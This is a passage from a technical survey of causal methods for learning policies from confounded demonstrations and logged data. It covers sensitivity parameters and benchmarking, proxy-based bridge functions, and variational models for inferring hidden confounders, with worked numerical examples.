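A hidden variable need not resemble the recorded ones. De Bartolomeis and colleagues note that the true confounding strength can differ arbitrarily from a benchmark, even with unlimited data. *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025) states that, for the marginal sensitivity model, the comparison assumes that omitting the confounder causes the same worst-case error as omitting the recorded variable.

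That assumption is particularly doubtful in imitation learning because drivers look at whatever helps them most, whether or not the engineers' sensors can pick it up. The drone misses the tail lights because of its camera angle, regardless of how much they matter to a driver.

In an extreme case, the record of the coin game with q = 0.8 might contain one irrelevant variable, such as the day of the week. Dropping it leaves every propensity unchanged, so the benchmark is 1, even though the true Γ is 4. *Calibrated sensitivity models* (2024) builds the benchmark into the sensitivity model, so if the recorded variables show no confounding, the model allows for no hidden confounding either.

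Even an analyst who judges relative strength correctly can end up with the wrong benchmark. Cinelli and Hazlett simulate an action with no effect and two independent, equally strong confounders, one recorded and one hidden. A regression that omits the hidden confounder estimates an effect of 0.5. Under the informal benchmark, accounting for a confounder like the recorded one would lower this estimate to 0.31, but it would actually lower it to zero. Part of the error arises because both confounders influence the action, which makes them correlated among cases with the same action. The recorded confounder's apparent link to the outcome then absorbs some of the hidden one's influence. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) reports a similar underestimate for a different sensitivity parameter.

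A benchmark for Γ avoids that distortion because it uses no outcomes, but it can still be too low. Suppose brake lights ahead and a wet road are independent, equally influential and each present half the time. Drivers brake 90% of the time when both are present, 50% with one and 10% with neither. The footage omits the lights, so drivers in it again brake 70% of the time on wet roads and 30% on dry ones, and the benchmark is 2.33. But on a wet road with brake lights ahead, the true odds of braking are 9 and the nominal odds are 2.33, so the true Γ is 9/2.33, or 3.86. In the two-action example, a limit of 2.33 would support action 1, but a limit of 3.86 would not.

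Cinelli and Hazlett give a formal bound that corrects the error in their simulation. To use it, one must specify how many times stronger the confounder could be than a chosen recorded variable. *Formal Covariate Benchmarking to Bound Omitted Variable Bias* (2023) explains that such bounds require the confounder to be uncorrelated with the recorded variables. Tail lights would probably fail this condition, since they come on when the car in front slows down, and the slowing changes the recorded speeds and distances.

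A misspecified propensity model can also bias the benchmark. Vízner simulated 5,000 people whose chance of treatment depended nonlinearly on one variable, then fitted a logistic regression with only linear effects. Omitting the nonlinearity shrank the coefficients of the other variables, which lowered the benchmark. Standard diagnostics did not detect the problem. He advises analysts to refit the propensities with a more flexible model and to treat any rise in the benchmark as a sign that the original benchmark was too low. A rise is not conclusive, though, because the benchmark is a maximum over all rounds, so the largest estimation error can also raise it.

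### The Booking.com analysis

*Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (Bach, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) describes a Booking.com analysis of whether customers who add a product such as a taxi transfer to a hotel booking book more accommodation in the next six months. An experiment would have meant forcing products on customers, so the analysts used records of more than 20 million trips. Loyal customers may be more likely both to add products and to book more accommodation, and the records capture loyalty only partly, through membership. The paper's figures come from simulated data because the real results are confidential.

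They use a formula for the bias from an omitted confounder:

|bias| = |ρ| · C_Y · C_D · S

C_Y² is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that the confounder explains, and C_D² is the proportional increase in the average odds of treatment from accounting for the confounder. ρ is the correlation between these two influences. Without further knowledge, analysts usually set it to its worst-case value, 1. They can compute the scale factor S from the data.

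The estimate in the simulated data was 0.123 extra bookings, with a robustness value of 5.4%. The analysts assumed that the hidden part of loyalty was as strong a confounder as the membership variables, which they chose because membership resembles loyalty. This gave a range of 0.084 to 0.162 for the effect. The true effect in the simulation was 0.070, so the range had the right sign but excluded the true value. The estimate was 0.053 too high, while the benchmark allowed for a bias of only 0.039. Sampling error may account for some of the difference, but even the lower confidence limit, 0.071, was slightly above the true effect.

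In the real analysis, benchmarking against all the loyalty measures together made the lower bound negative, but data scientists and domain experts judged confounding that strong to be implausible. Several intermediate benchmarks gave similar results, and the team concluded that the effect was positive and fairly robust. That conclusion depended on a judgement about which benchmark to believe. The team had fixed the sample, hypotheses, treatment and outcome in advance, but Bach and colleagues do not say that it had also fixed the benchmarks. Choosing them in advance would make it harder to dismiss one because its result is unwelcome.

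Setting ρ to 1 can also be far too cautious. In *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026), the recorded variable with the strongest link to general product performance was total device usage. Its ρ was about 0.10, so by the formula, leaving it out causes about a tenth of the worst-case bias. The marginal sensitivity model has no counterpart to ρ, so an analyst who knows that the two influences are only weakly correlated can't use that to narrow the bounds.

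### Evidence from trials and negative controls

A randomised trial shows what happens when nobody's hidden information influences the action. De Bartolomeis and colleagues use one to find a lower bound on Γ:

1. Estimate the action's average effect from the trial.
2. Compute the range of effects that the logged data allow at Γ = 1, for the population the trial represents.
3. If the trial's estimate lies further outside this range than sampling error can explain, raise Γ slightly and compute the range again.
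4. Report the first Γ that passes the test.

With enough data, the true Γ is at least this large with the chosen confidence, for example 95%. The method assumes that the effect is the same in both populations among people with the same values of the recorded variables, and that everyone in the trial has counterparts in the logged data. If the first assumption fails, a difference between the populations can show up in the test as confounding.

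The bound can be far below the true Γ, because a hidden variable can strongly influence the action without biasing the result. If the hidden variable were unrelated to the outcome, the trial and the logged data would agree, and the bound would be 1. The bound approaches the true value only when the hidden variable is highly informative about the outcome.

The method can also miss confounding that does matter. In the coin game with q = 0.8, the record overstates the value of both actions by 0.3, so the estimated difference between them is correct and the bound is 1. De Bartolomeis and colleagues acknowledge that biases can cancel in this way. An analyst who compares each action's value separately would find that each is worth 0.5 in the trial, and the smallest Γ whose interval contains 0.5 is 4. This comparison requires the average rewards, not just their difference, to carry over from the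 trial.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues applied their method to the Women's Health Initiative, the hormone therapy study that Kallus and Zhou used. Here the suspected confounder is the time since a woman started the therapy, rather than exercise or diet. When the lower bound exceeds the breakdown value, they flag the observational result as too confounded to trust.

| Outcome | Women included | Breakdown value | Lower bound on Γ | Flagged? |
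|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | Including past users | 1.164 | 1.224 | Yes |
| Coronary heart disease | No past users | 1.017 | 1.009 | No |
| Stroke | Including past users | 1.172 | 1.207 | Yes |
| Stroke | No past users | 1.017 | 1.052 | Yes |

The margins are narrow, but the pattern agrees with epidemiologists' view that other hidden factors still affect the stroke result. A test for any confounding at all would have flagged all four. The table also shows that a Γ that looks negligible can overturn a finding. At Γ = 1.2, hidden information can raise a probability of 50% to only about 55%.

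Without a trial, an analyst can look for a negative control outcome, which is an outcome that the action cannot affect. Suppose physicians give a drug to half their patients, and 60% of the treated patients but only 40% of the others later need a dental filling. If the drug has no effect on teeth, the two groups must have differed in some other way. De Bartolomeis and colleagues point out that existing tests of this kind detect confounding but do not measure its strength.

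Their search for a lower bound could be adapted, however, because the drug's true effect on fillings is zero. The smallest Γ whose interval includes zero is 1.5. This figure reflects only hidden variables that affect dental health. Those that affect the outcome of interest may be weaker or stronger.

### Expert judgement and the meaning of Γ

People who know the task may be able to say how far hidden information could move a decision, provided the analyst asks about probabilities instead of odds ratios. This table gives the range of true propensities that each Γ allows:

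| Γ | Nominal propensity 10% | Nominal propensity 50% | Nominal propensity 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7% to 14% | 40% to 60% | 86% to 93% |
| 2 | 5% to 18% | 33% to 67% | 82% to 95% |
| 4 | 3% to 31% | 20% to 80% | 69% to 97% |
| 10 | 1% to 53% | 9% to 91% | 47% to 99% |

An interviewer could show a driver situations in which the footage implies a 50% chance of braking, then ask how high and how low the chance could be given everything the driver saw. Answers of 80% and 20% imply a Γ of 4. An answer of "always" means no finite Γ is valid.

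Researchers disagree about whether a sensitivity parameter needs such an interpretation. In Jun and Zincenko's account of the dispute, Masten and Poirier follow Rosenbaum in holding that it does not always need one. For them, it is enough that the assumption of no confounding may be false, and an analyst can study how the results change without having a particular reason in mind. Heckman argued that such analyses would have more influence if they used explicit and interpretable economic models. Cinelli and Hazlett likewise want parameters to match what investigators think they mean.

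They criticise Hosman and colleagues' method for asking analysts to judge a confounder's link to the treatment by its t-value, a measure of statistical significance that grows with the sample. A t-value of 200 means that the confounder explains nearly all the remaining variation in treatment if there are 100 degrees of freedom (roughly, independent observations), but less than 0.5% if there are 10 million. An analyst could easily call a t-value implausible without noticing that the judgement depends on the sample size.

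Jun and Zincenko agree with Heckman, because a researcher who understands a deviation can judge how likely it is. Yet their parameter, the number of hidden types of people, is easy to understand but hard to choose. Few analysts could say with confidence whether their job-training data contain two types or three, and the choice changes the result considerably.

The position of Rosenbaum, Masten and Poirier is reasonable for reporting how fragile a finding is, because readers can judge a breakdown value for themselves. But an imitator has to act, so somebody must defend a particular limit on confounding strength, or at least say which side of the breakdown value it lies on, and that requires understanding what the limit rules out. Cinelli and Hazlett also reject universal thresholds. A robustness value of 15% may not be reassuring when nobody knows what drove the choice of treatment, but it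 can be persuasive when the recorded variables account for almost all of that choice.

### What a wrong limit costs

If Γ is too small, the guarantee is false, as with the coin game's lower bound of 0.7 at Γ = 2. If Γ is too large, a learner that compares policies with a baseline may never choose anything else. Hess and colleagues simulated data with a true Γ of 7 and tried assumed values from 1 to 100. Kallus and Zhou's method improved as the assumed value approached 7, then quickly fell back towards the baseline. Even at 100, Hess and colleagues' method, which maximises worst-case value, did better than an estimator that ignored confounding.

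Tuning Γ for performance may not recover its true value. In a second test, Hess and colleagues started from a randomised trial of four treatment options for stroke. They deleted 60% of the untreated patients with above-average blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average blood pressure, then removed the blood pressure variable. If the four options were equally common beforehand, these deletions create a true Γ of at most 3.1, but their method performed best at Γ = 24. The strength of the confounding can't explain why such a large value worked best, though noise or a general benefit from caution could. Tuning Γ for performance also requires trial data, which most imitators don't have.

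### Calibration with demonstrations

Benchmarking uses only states and actions, so an analyst can do it with demonstrations alone. Computing a policy's breakdown value also requires rewards, unless the analyst can calculate them from the recorded states using a known formula.

In a task with many steps, the analyst has to drop a variable from the entire history. Suppose a hospital records blood pressure every hour. Removing only the latest reading barely changes the propensities, because the earlier readings nearly determine it. A variable that the hospital never recorded is missing at every hour, so the analyst has to remove the whole series for a fair comparison. A single Γ for all steps must also be large enough for the step where hidden information had the most influence.

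Small differences in the limit Γ matter more over many steps. In the earlier ward example, the guaranteed share of patients still stable after ten days on the drug is 20% with Γ = 2 and 11% with Γ = 3.

An experiment can give a lower bound on Γ even without recorded rewards, because the next state can serve as the outcome. In the earlier shop example, ordering nothing led to full shelves with probability 0.1 in the record and 0.82 under a policy. If the manager ordered nothing on a tenth of the days when the shop was empty, Γ must be at least 9 to be consistent with both probabilities.

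Engineers could also record the missing variable for a small sample. They could use cameras in a few cars to film the tail lights ahead, then compare the propensities with and without that information. The comparison would measure how strongly the lights influenced braking, or show that the drivers always braked when they saw the lights.

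## Proxy variables for the hidden state

A hidden variable that nobody can record may still leave traces in the data. For example, a blood test and a nurse's triage score each partly reveal how ill a patient was. With two such proxies of the right kinds, an analyst can calculate a policy's exact value without assuming any limit on the confounder's strength. Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen introduced this method, called proximal causal inference, for single decisions in 2018.

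### What the two proxies must satisfy

Suppose U is the severity of an illness, which physicians judge at the bedside but do not record. The action-side proxy, Z, may influence the treatment. But among patients with the same U and treatment, Z must carry no further information about recovery or the other proxy. A triage score qualifies if physicians read it and it has no effect of its own on recovery.

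The outcome-side proxy, W, may be related to recovery, but among patients with the same U, it must be unrelated to the treatment and to Z. A blood sample taken before treatment qualifies if the result came back too late to influence the physician.

U must also capture all the confounding that the recorded state does not, and every action must have a nonzero probability at every value of U.

Grouping patients by their proxy values would remove only part of the confounding, because the proxies are imperfect. The analyst instead looks for a bridge function h(w, x), a function of the outcome-side proxy and the action that satisfies this equation for every value z:

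E[Y | Z = z, X = x] = Σ h(w, x) · P(W = w | Z = z, X = x), summed over w

The value of always choosing x is then the average of h over the whole record:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ h(w, x) · P(W = w), summed over w

This works if, among cases with the same U, h(W, x) has the same average as the reward from action x. The analyst can check this only for each value of Z, not for each value of U. Completeness requires the proxies to distinguish all values of U, so that a function with the right average at every z also has the right average at every u. When the variables take finitely many values, Z and W each need at least as many values as U, and the matrix of probabilities P(w | z, x) must have rank equal to the number of values of U.

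### Solving the coin example

Add two sensors to the coin game with q = 0.8. Each reports the hidden coin U correctly in 80% of rounds, and their errors are independent. One sensor serves as Z and the other as W. After action 1, the record shows:

| Z | Average reward | Share of rounds with W = 0 | Share of rounds with W = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.941 | 0.765 | 0.235 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

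The bridge function for action 1 has two unknown values, h(0) and h(1), and each row gives one equation:

0.765 · h(0) + 0.235 · h(1) = 0.941
0.5 · h(0) + 0.5 · h(1) = 0.5

The inverse of the matrix on the left has rows (1.889, −0.889) and (−1.889, 2.889). Multiplying it by the two average rewards gives h(0) = 1.333 and h(1) = −0.333. Since W is 0 in half of all rounds, the value of always choosing action 1 is 0.5 × 1.333 − 0.5 × 0.333 = 0.5, which is correct. The no-assumption interval for this value was 0.4 to 0.9, and ordinary adjustment for both sensors would give 0.66. The bridge values lie outside the range of the reward because they amplify an imperfect signal.

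Either fixed action earns the imitator only 0.5, even when it knows these values, while the expert earns 0.8. If the imitator can read W when it acts, it can also earn 0.8 by always choosing the opposite of the reading. The analyst can confirm this from the record with the same equations, by counting a reward only where the recorded action matches the policy's choice. A proxy can therefore reduce the information shortfall as well as the identification shortfall.

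Proxies don't help when the expert never errs. Action 1 occurs only when U = 0, so W is 0 in 80% of those rounds whatever Z is. The two rows of the matrix are therefore identical, and it has no inverse.

### How weak proxies inflate the error

Inverting the matrix becomes harder as the sensors get closer to guessing. The table applies the standard large-sample formula to the coin example:

| Accuracy of each sensor | h(0) and h(1) | Standard error with 10,000 rounds | Rounds needed for a standard error of 0.01 |
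|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.125 and −0.125 | 0.008 | 7,000 |
| 80% | 1.333 and −0.333 | 0.016 | 26,000 |
| 70% | 1.75 and −0.75 | 0.039 | 150,000 |
| 60% | 3 and −2 | 0.16 | 2.7 million |
| 55% | 5.5 and −4.5 | 0.66 | 44 million |

Going from 60% to 55% halves each sensor's advantage over guessing and multiplies the number of rounds needed by about 16. The last row is probably optimistic for 10,000 rounds, because the shares of W = 0 in the two rows of the matrix differ there by only 0.006, while the sampling error in that difference is about 0.014. The estimated difference could easily have the wrong sign. With sensors this weak, the no-assumption interval is more informative than the proxy estimate.

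### Past and present observations as proxies

In a task with many steps, the record may supply both proxies without extra sensors. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit, 2020) models such a task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The true state U changes from step to step and produces an observation O at each one. The expert acts on U, but the record contains only observations, actions and rewards. Given the current state, the previous observation carries no further information about the current one, so the two observations can serve as Z and W.

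Their theorem gives the new policy's expected reward at step t as a sum over all observable histories. Each term multiplies the probability that the new policy takes the recorded actions, the recorded probabilities of the last reward and observation, and a chain of matrices, one for each step i:

G_i = P(O_i | a_i, O_{i−1})⁻¹ · P(O_i, o_{i−1} | a_{i−1}, O_{i−2})

Capital letters stand for all possible values of a variable, and small letters for the values in the history. Each inverse does what the matrix inversion did in the coin example, and the second factor carries the result to the next step. The first step also needs an observation made before the task began.

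The theorem applies only if every matrix to be inverted is invertible and there are at least as many possible observations as states. Together, these conditions require the two numbers to be equal, because the rank of each matrix can't exceed the number of states. If there are more possible observations than states, the analyst has to merge some observations first.

When states and observations are binary, the previous observation works as a proxy if it changes the probability of the current one, whatever the action. Tennenholtz and colleagues note that this condition fails when the hidden state is drawn independently at every step, as in the coin game, because past observations then carry no information about the current state. The method therefore suits the persistent confounders that most Γ-based bounds for long tasks exclude. Suppose a patient's hidden condition stays the same from one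 day to the next with probability 0.9, and a daily reading reports it correctly 80% of the time. Yesterday's reading then matches today's condition 74% of the time. If the condition were equally likely to change or stay the same, they would match 50% of the time, and yesterday's reading would be useless as a proxy.

The sum also grows very quickly. With four possible observations and two actions, there are more than a billion histories of ten steps.

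### Separating what is hidden from what is not

A general POMDP treats the whole state as hidden, even if the record contains most of it. Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore propose a decoupled POMDP, in which the state has a recorded part and a hidden part, and the hidden part produces its own observation. If a patient has 100 possible recorded conditions and the physician's private impressions take four values, the general model has 400 hidden states, while the decoupled model needs only 4-by-4 matrices. The analyst can also choose which recorded conditions to build the matrices from, and so avoid matrices that are nearly impossible to invert. However, the decoupled model requires an extra independence condition between earlier recorded states and later hidden ones.

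They tested this version on simulated patients. The hidden variables were the doctor's mood and how well the patient looked to the doctor, and the proxy stood for something like a sentiment score computed from the doctor's notes. A number between 0 and 1 set how strongly the hidden variables affected treatments and rewards. In a typical environment, the proxy estimate stayed accurate as this number increased, but the error of ordinary importance sampling grew. Above 0.3, importance sampling wrongly ranked the new policy above the recorded one.

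The researchers also searched for unfavourable environments. In one, the matrices were nearly singular, and the proxy estimate became noisy under strong confounding. In another, importance sampling was unbiased despite the confounding. The noise is a concern for practical use because it appeared even with ten million trajectories of only four steps and a hidden part of the state that had only four values.

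Importance sampling can fail badly without proxies. In a six-state example from the same paper, with a reward parameter of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, the recorded policy has a value of 0.59 and the new policy has a value of 0.12, but importance sampling estimates the new policy's value as 0.62.

### Estimating bridge functions over many steps

*Proximal Reinforcement Learning*, by Bennett and Kallus (2021), extends the theorem to continuous states and observations. They find that the extended formula is a poor basis for estimation because it combines steps from different trajectories in every possible way. With 1,000 three-step trajectories, that means averaging a billion terms.

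Their alternative treats each step as its own proxy problem and adds a second function, the action bridge q. Among cases with the same U and action x, q(Z, x) must average 1 / P(x | U), the weight an analyst who could see U would use. In the coin example with 80% sensors, q for action 1 is 0 when Z = 0 and 6.25 when Z = 1. Rounds with action 1, Z = 1 and a reward make up 8% of the record, which again gives 0.08 × 6.25 = 0.5.

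For a single decision, their estimator of the value of always choosing x is the average over all rounds of

h(W, x) + [1 if X = x, otherwise 0] · q(Z, x) · (Y − h(W, x))

An error in h affects the result only to the extent that q is also wrong, and vice versa. In longer tasks, the analyst estimates the action bridges from the first step to the last and then the outcome bridges from the last to the first. Bennett and Kallus prove that the estimator is efficient under further technical conditions. The variance grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, or faster if the equations become harder to solve at later steps.

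The choice of proxies limits which policies the analyst can evaluate:

| Action-side proxy | Outcome-side proxy | What the policy may use |
|---|---|---|
| Previous observation | Current observation | Current observation only |
| Observation from k steps ago | Current observation | Data from the last k steps, including the current one |
| A sensor that the policy will not have | The other current sensors | The whole history except that sensor |

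In the second row, a policy with a longer memory needs an older and therefore weaker proxy. For the patient with daily readings, a reading from five days ago matches the current condition 60% of the time, and one from ten days ago matches it 53% of the time. The setup in the third row avoids this problem if the two sets of sensors are independent given the state. Engineers could arrange this by fitting an extra sensor to the cars they record, even if the imitator's car won't have one.

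Bennett and Kallus first tested the estimator on a task with three states, where each observation was wrong 20% of the time. They used between 200 and 10,000 three-step trajectories and repeated each test 100 times. Their estimates approached the true value for all three policies. A method that treated the observation as the true state had less variance but was clearly biased for two of the policies. The extended version of the earlier theorem generally did poorly.

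Bennett and Kallus report that their method also helps in their second test, which uses simulated sepsis patients. For a quarter of patients, the record shows "not diabetic" whether or not they have diabetes. A diabetic patient with a suppressed diagnosis therefore produces the same observation as a non-diabetic patient with the same vital signs, so the current observation doesn't distinguish all the hidden states. If that observation is the only outcome-side proxy, their rank condition for finite problems fails. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still work well, but the condition can't be the reason.

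### Learning a policy from proxies

Choosing the policy with the highest estimated value is risky when some estimates are much noisier than others. Lu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimism in the Face of Confounders*, combine bridge functions with a worst-case rule. For each policy π, their bridge functions b satisfy

E[ b_t(A_t, W_t) | A_t, Z_t ] = E[ π(A_t | O_t, history) · ( R_t + discount factor · Σ b_{t+1}(a, W_{t+1}) ) | A_t, Z_t ]

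where the sum is over the actions a at the next step. This resembles the Bellman equation, and the policy's value is the average of b₁(a, W₁), summed over the actions.

With limited data, many sequences of functions fit this equation almost equally well. Lu and colleagues keep every sequence whose fitting error is close to the lowest achievable, and score each policy by the lowest value it gets from any of them. Their algorithm selects the policy with the highest score. In the coin example with 10,000 rounds, a similar 95% confidence lower limit for always choosing action 1 would be about 0.47 with 80% sensors and 0.23 with 60% sensors.

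The resulting policy falls short of the best policy in its class by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of trajectories. Lu and colleagues only need the record to cover the situations that the best policy would encounter. The class contains only policies that use observations, so the guarantee doesn't extend to an expert that sees the hidden state. For policies that use the whole history, they use the single observation from before the task began as the action-side proxy at every step, and it may reveal very little about the hidden state by the end of a long task. The paper has no experiments.

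### Imitation without rewards

All these methods need recorded rewards. Bo and Ghassami use proxies with demonstrations alone, by changing what the analyst tries to recover. Their target is the action that the driver would choose most often at a given speed, across all roads. The driver's action replaces the reward, and the current speed replaces the action. The previous speed serves as Z, and a noisy slip sensor, which partly reveals the road's grip, serves as W.

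As before, 70% of roads are dry, and the driver brakes hard only on those. The sensor reads "dry" on 90% of dry roads and 10% of icy ones. For cars that are now going slowly, the record might show:

| Previous speed | Driver brakes hard | Sensor reads "dry" |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10% | 18% |
| Fast | 40% | 42% |

Hard braking rises by 1.25 percentage points for every percentage point increase in the sensor's "dry" readings. Over all roads, the sensor reads "dry" 66% of the time, which is 24 points above the rate in the second row. The driver would therefore brake hard on 40% + 1.25 × 24% = 70% of roads, which is correct. Solving for the bridge function gives the same answer. A clone that uses speed alone would again brake gently.

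The positivity condition now applies to speed, so each speed must have some chance of occurring on every kind of road. The hidden variable can fully determine the driver's action, so this method works for experts for whom the value-based methods fail.

The target policy doesn't use the sensor when it drives, so recalibrating the sensor can't affect it. The policy also stays the same if the roads' effect on speed changes, as long as the mix of roads does not. But at low speed it agrees with the driver on 70% of roads, while a policy that followed the sensor would agree on 90%. If the sensor's readings were reversed in a new car, the sensor-following policy would agree on only 10%. Bo and Ghassami accept that using the measurements is usually better when nothing changes between training and use.

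In their simulations, clones based on the state alone got worse when the dynamics changed, and clones that also used the sensor got worse when the sensor changed. Their method remained stable in both cases. They also tested it on real intensive-care records, with vital signs as the state and blood lactate as the hidden variable. The records contained no treatments, so a formula generated the clinicians' actions and the noisy lactate readings. Their method had lower error than the clones when the researchers reversed the sensor's readings and when they tested on patients with at least 12 hours in intensive care and lactate in the top 10%.

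The simulated actions and readings satisfy the independence conditions by design, so these tests can't show whether real clinicians and sensors would. The theory also doesn't cover the second result, because selecting patients with very high lactate changes the distribution of the hidden variable, and the target is guaranteed to be stable only when that distribution stays roughly the same.

### Why the data cannot confirm completeness

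An analyst can check whether the matrix P(w | z, x) is invertible, but not how many values U has. Suppose the two sensors in the coin game track a second coin that is unrelated to the action and the reward. If each sensor is 80% accurate, the matrix has rows (0.68, 0.32) and (0.32, 0.68) and is easy to invert. The average reward after action 1 is 0.8 for both values of Z, so the bridge function is 0.8 everywhere and the estimated value is 0.8. The true value is 0.5. As in the game without sensors, an environment with no confounder would produce the same data, so no test on these data could reveal the mistake.

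Bennett and Kallus, and Lu and colleagues, assume that suitable bridge functions exist instead of assuming completeness. Under this weaker assumption, several bridge functions can fit, and all of them give the same value. But the assumption still refers to U, so it also fails with the second coin.

Proxies with more values allow partial checks of the assumptions. U has at least as many values as the rank of the matrix, so a rank of five rules out a binary confounder. If Z has more values than W, there are more equations than unknowns, and if no function solves them all, at least one assumption must be false. Passing this check doesn't prove the assumptions true, because the second coin would usually pass it too.

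Values of U that are rare in the record can matter a great deal, as the braking example shows. Suppose 40% of roads are gravel, 30% are dry and 30% are icy. Suppose also that the sensor reads gravel as dry, and that drivers almost never go slowly on gravel but brake gently when they do. The record at low speed would look nearly the same as before, and the sensor would still read "dry" 66% of the time overall. The method would again estimate that the driver brakes hard on 70% of roads, but the true figure would be 30%, so the imitator would learn the wrong action.

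### What remains when the proxies fall short

The no-assumption bounds and bounds based on a correct Γ remain valid no matter how much of the hidden state the proxies fail to capture. Proxies that are too weak or too few to identify a value can still narrow these bounds if the analyst knows something about their errors.

Suppose the coin record contains only one sensor, of unknown accuracy. The analyst assumes that U has two values, that the sensor is equally likely to err in either direction, and that its errors are unrelated to the action or the reward. If the sensor were perfect, its reading W would equal the confounder U, and adjusting for W would give a value of 0.72 for always choosing action 1. A less accurate sensor implies a lower value, because more confounding remains after the adjustment.

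The data also limit how inaccurate the sensor can be. In rounds where action 1 earned a reward, 80% of the readings are 0. A sensor that is right less than 80% of the time could not produce that split, even if U were 0 in all of those rounds. At 80% accuracy, the implied value is 0.5, so the value lies between 0.5 and 0.72. This interval is sharp under the stated assumptions. Without the sensor, the interval is 0.4 to 0.9. If laboratory tests showed that the sensor is right at most 90% of the time, the upper limit would fall from 0.72 to 0.66.

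A sensor with a true accuracy of 60% would give an interval from 0.5 to 0.79, which is still better than having no sensor. Most of the improvement comes from assuming that U has only two values, and we can't confirm that from the record either.

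## Inferring the confounder with a learned latent-variable model

Proxy methods use bridge functions in place of the hidden variable, without recovering it. Other researchers try to reconstruct the variable itself. They train neural networks to reproduce the process that generated the data, including a latent variable that is absent from the data, and then test policies inside the trained model.

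### From a fitted model to a policy's value

The method has three steps:

1. Choose a latent variable u with a simple prior distribution, usually a bell curve, and a causal diagram that shows which recorded variables it affects.
2. Train networks that generate those variables from u, so that the model as a whole produces records like the real ones.
3. To find the reward from setting an action, average the model's predicted reward for that action over the prior distribution of u.

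The second step would normally require adding up the probability of the record over every possible u, which is intractable with neural networks. Variational inference avoids this with an extra network, the encoder, which takes a recorded episode and returns a distribution q over likely values of u. All the networks then train together to maximise a lower bound on the log-probability of the record:

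log P(record) ≥ E_q[ log P(record | u) ] − KL(q, prior)

The first term is higher when the encoder's values of u help the model reproduce the record. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as q moves away from the prior. This kind of model is a variational autoencoder.

The third step corrects for confounding. A survey by da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, puts the two possible averages side by side:

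average reward recorded after x = Σ E[Y | s, x, u] · P(u | s, x)

average reward when a policy sets x = Σ E[Y | s, x, u] · P(u | s)

In the coin game with q = 0.8, action 1 is rewarded only when the hidden coin is 0. The coin is 0 in 80% of the rounds where the expert chose action 1, but in only half of all rounds. The first average is therefore 0.8 and the second is 0.5, the true value. If the fitted model is correct, this calculation removes the confounding completely.

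### An early version for tasks with many steps

Lu, Schölkopf and Hernández-Lobato (2018), in *Deconfounding Reinforcement Learning in Observational Settings*, applied the method to logged data from multi-step tasks, and believed they were the first to address confounding in that setting. (This Lu is not the lead author of the pessimistic proxy method.) Their model has a latent state that changes from step to step and produces noisy observations, such as images, and a confounder u that stays fixed throughout the episode and influences the observations, actions and rewards. Their example of a confounder is socio-economic status, which affects a patient's general health and the medicines the patient can get.

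They combine the fitted model with actor-critic learning, which trains a policy (the actor) alongside an estimate of future reward (the critic). They train the policy inside the model and average its rewards over u. In practice, they draw u from the encoder's output for recorded episodes instead of from the prior. With a well-fitted model, this makes no difference if the episodes come from the whole record, but using only episodes with a particular action would reintroduce the confounding.

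To test the method, Lu and colleagues added a hidden binary variable to three standard problems. In the main one, the policy swings a pendulum, and the training record consists of 140,000 sequences of five noisy images. The hidden variable affects how often the recorded action is a strong or weak push and how much extra reward each earns. The new method earned more reward than a method that used a model without the hidden variable and one that trained directly on the record. Both alternatives chose the weak push more than half the time, although the strong push is better.

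A model could pass this test with a badly wrong estimate of the difference between the two kinds of action, because it only has to identify the better one. On the other two problems, the encoder sorted the episodes into two clear clusters even though the prior was a single bell curve. Lu and colleagues took this as evidence that the model can learn the confounder with an inaccurate prior, but later work casts doubt on this conclusion.

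The approach is still in use. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues report that their algorithm, which infers a confounder from trajectories, closed 101% of the gap between a standard agent and an oracle on benchmarks they designed themselves.

### Why a clone misreads its own actions

The method in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) needs only demonstrations and some practice in the environment, not the recorded rewards that Lu and colleagues' method requires. Its latent variable also stays fixed for a whole trajectory, but it affects how the environment responds to actions. The imitator can use the full history so far to learn about the latent variable as it acts.

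Behavioural cloning trains the imitator to infer the confounder incorrectly. A human driver who knows from the forecast that the road is icy slows down, so high speed in the demonstrations is good evidence of a dry road. The imitator chooses its own speed without the forecast, but it still treats that speed as evidence that there is no ice, and keeps driving fast.

Vuorio and colleagues illustrate the error with a bandit from earlier work by Ortega and others. One of five arms is special and pays 75% of the time, while each of the others pays 25%. The expert knows which arm is special and pulls it 60% of the time, and each other arm 10% of the time. An imitator that copies the expert has no idea where to start, so it pulls one arm at random. Bayes' rule then gives these beliefs about that arm:

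| | Belief of a perfect clone that the arm is special | Belief based only on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 20% | 20% |
| After a success | 82% | 43% |
| After a failure | 33% | 8% |

After an arm fails, the clone assigns a higher probability to that arm being special than it did before the pull. In the demonstrations, the expert was six times as likely to pull an arm if it was special, and a failure is only three times as likely if the arm is not special, so the pull raises the probability more than the failure lowers it. The clone therefore tends to repeat its first choice, whichever arm that was.

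The correct belief ignores the probability of the imitator's own actions and uses only what followed them:

belief in u ∝ P(u) · Π P(next state | state, action, u), multiplied over all past steps

A policy that copies the expert under this belief is called the interventional policy. Like averaging over the prior, it relies on the fact that setting an action reveals nothing about u, although the action's consequences do. The clone's error is worst when the expert is nearly deterministic and the environment is noisy. When the expert is more random and the environment is less noisy, most of the evidence about u comes from the environment, and the clone does about as well as the interventional policy.

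### Learning the right inference from exploration

Training the encoder on demonstrations would teach it the same mistake. Vuorio and colleagues therefore train it on trajectories that the imitator generates itself:

1. The imitator acts in the environment, and the encoder learns to infer a latent variable that helps predict the next state. The imitator cannot see u, so its choice of actions adds no evidence beyond what it has already observed.
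2. The trained encoder infers a value of the latent variable for each expert demonstration.
3. The imitator learns by behavioural cloning to predict the expert's action from the state and the inferred value.

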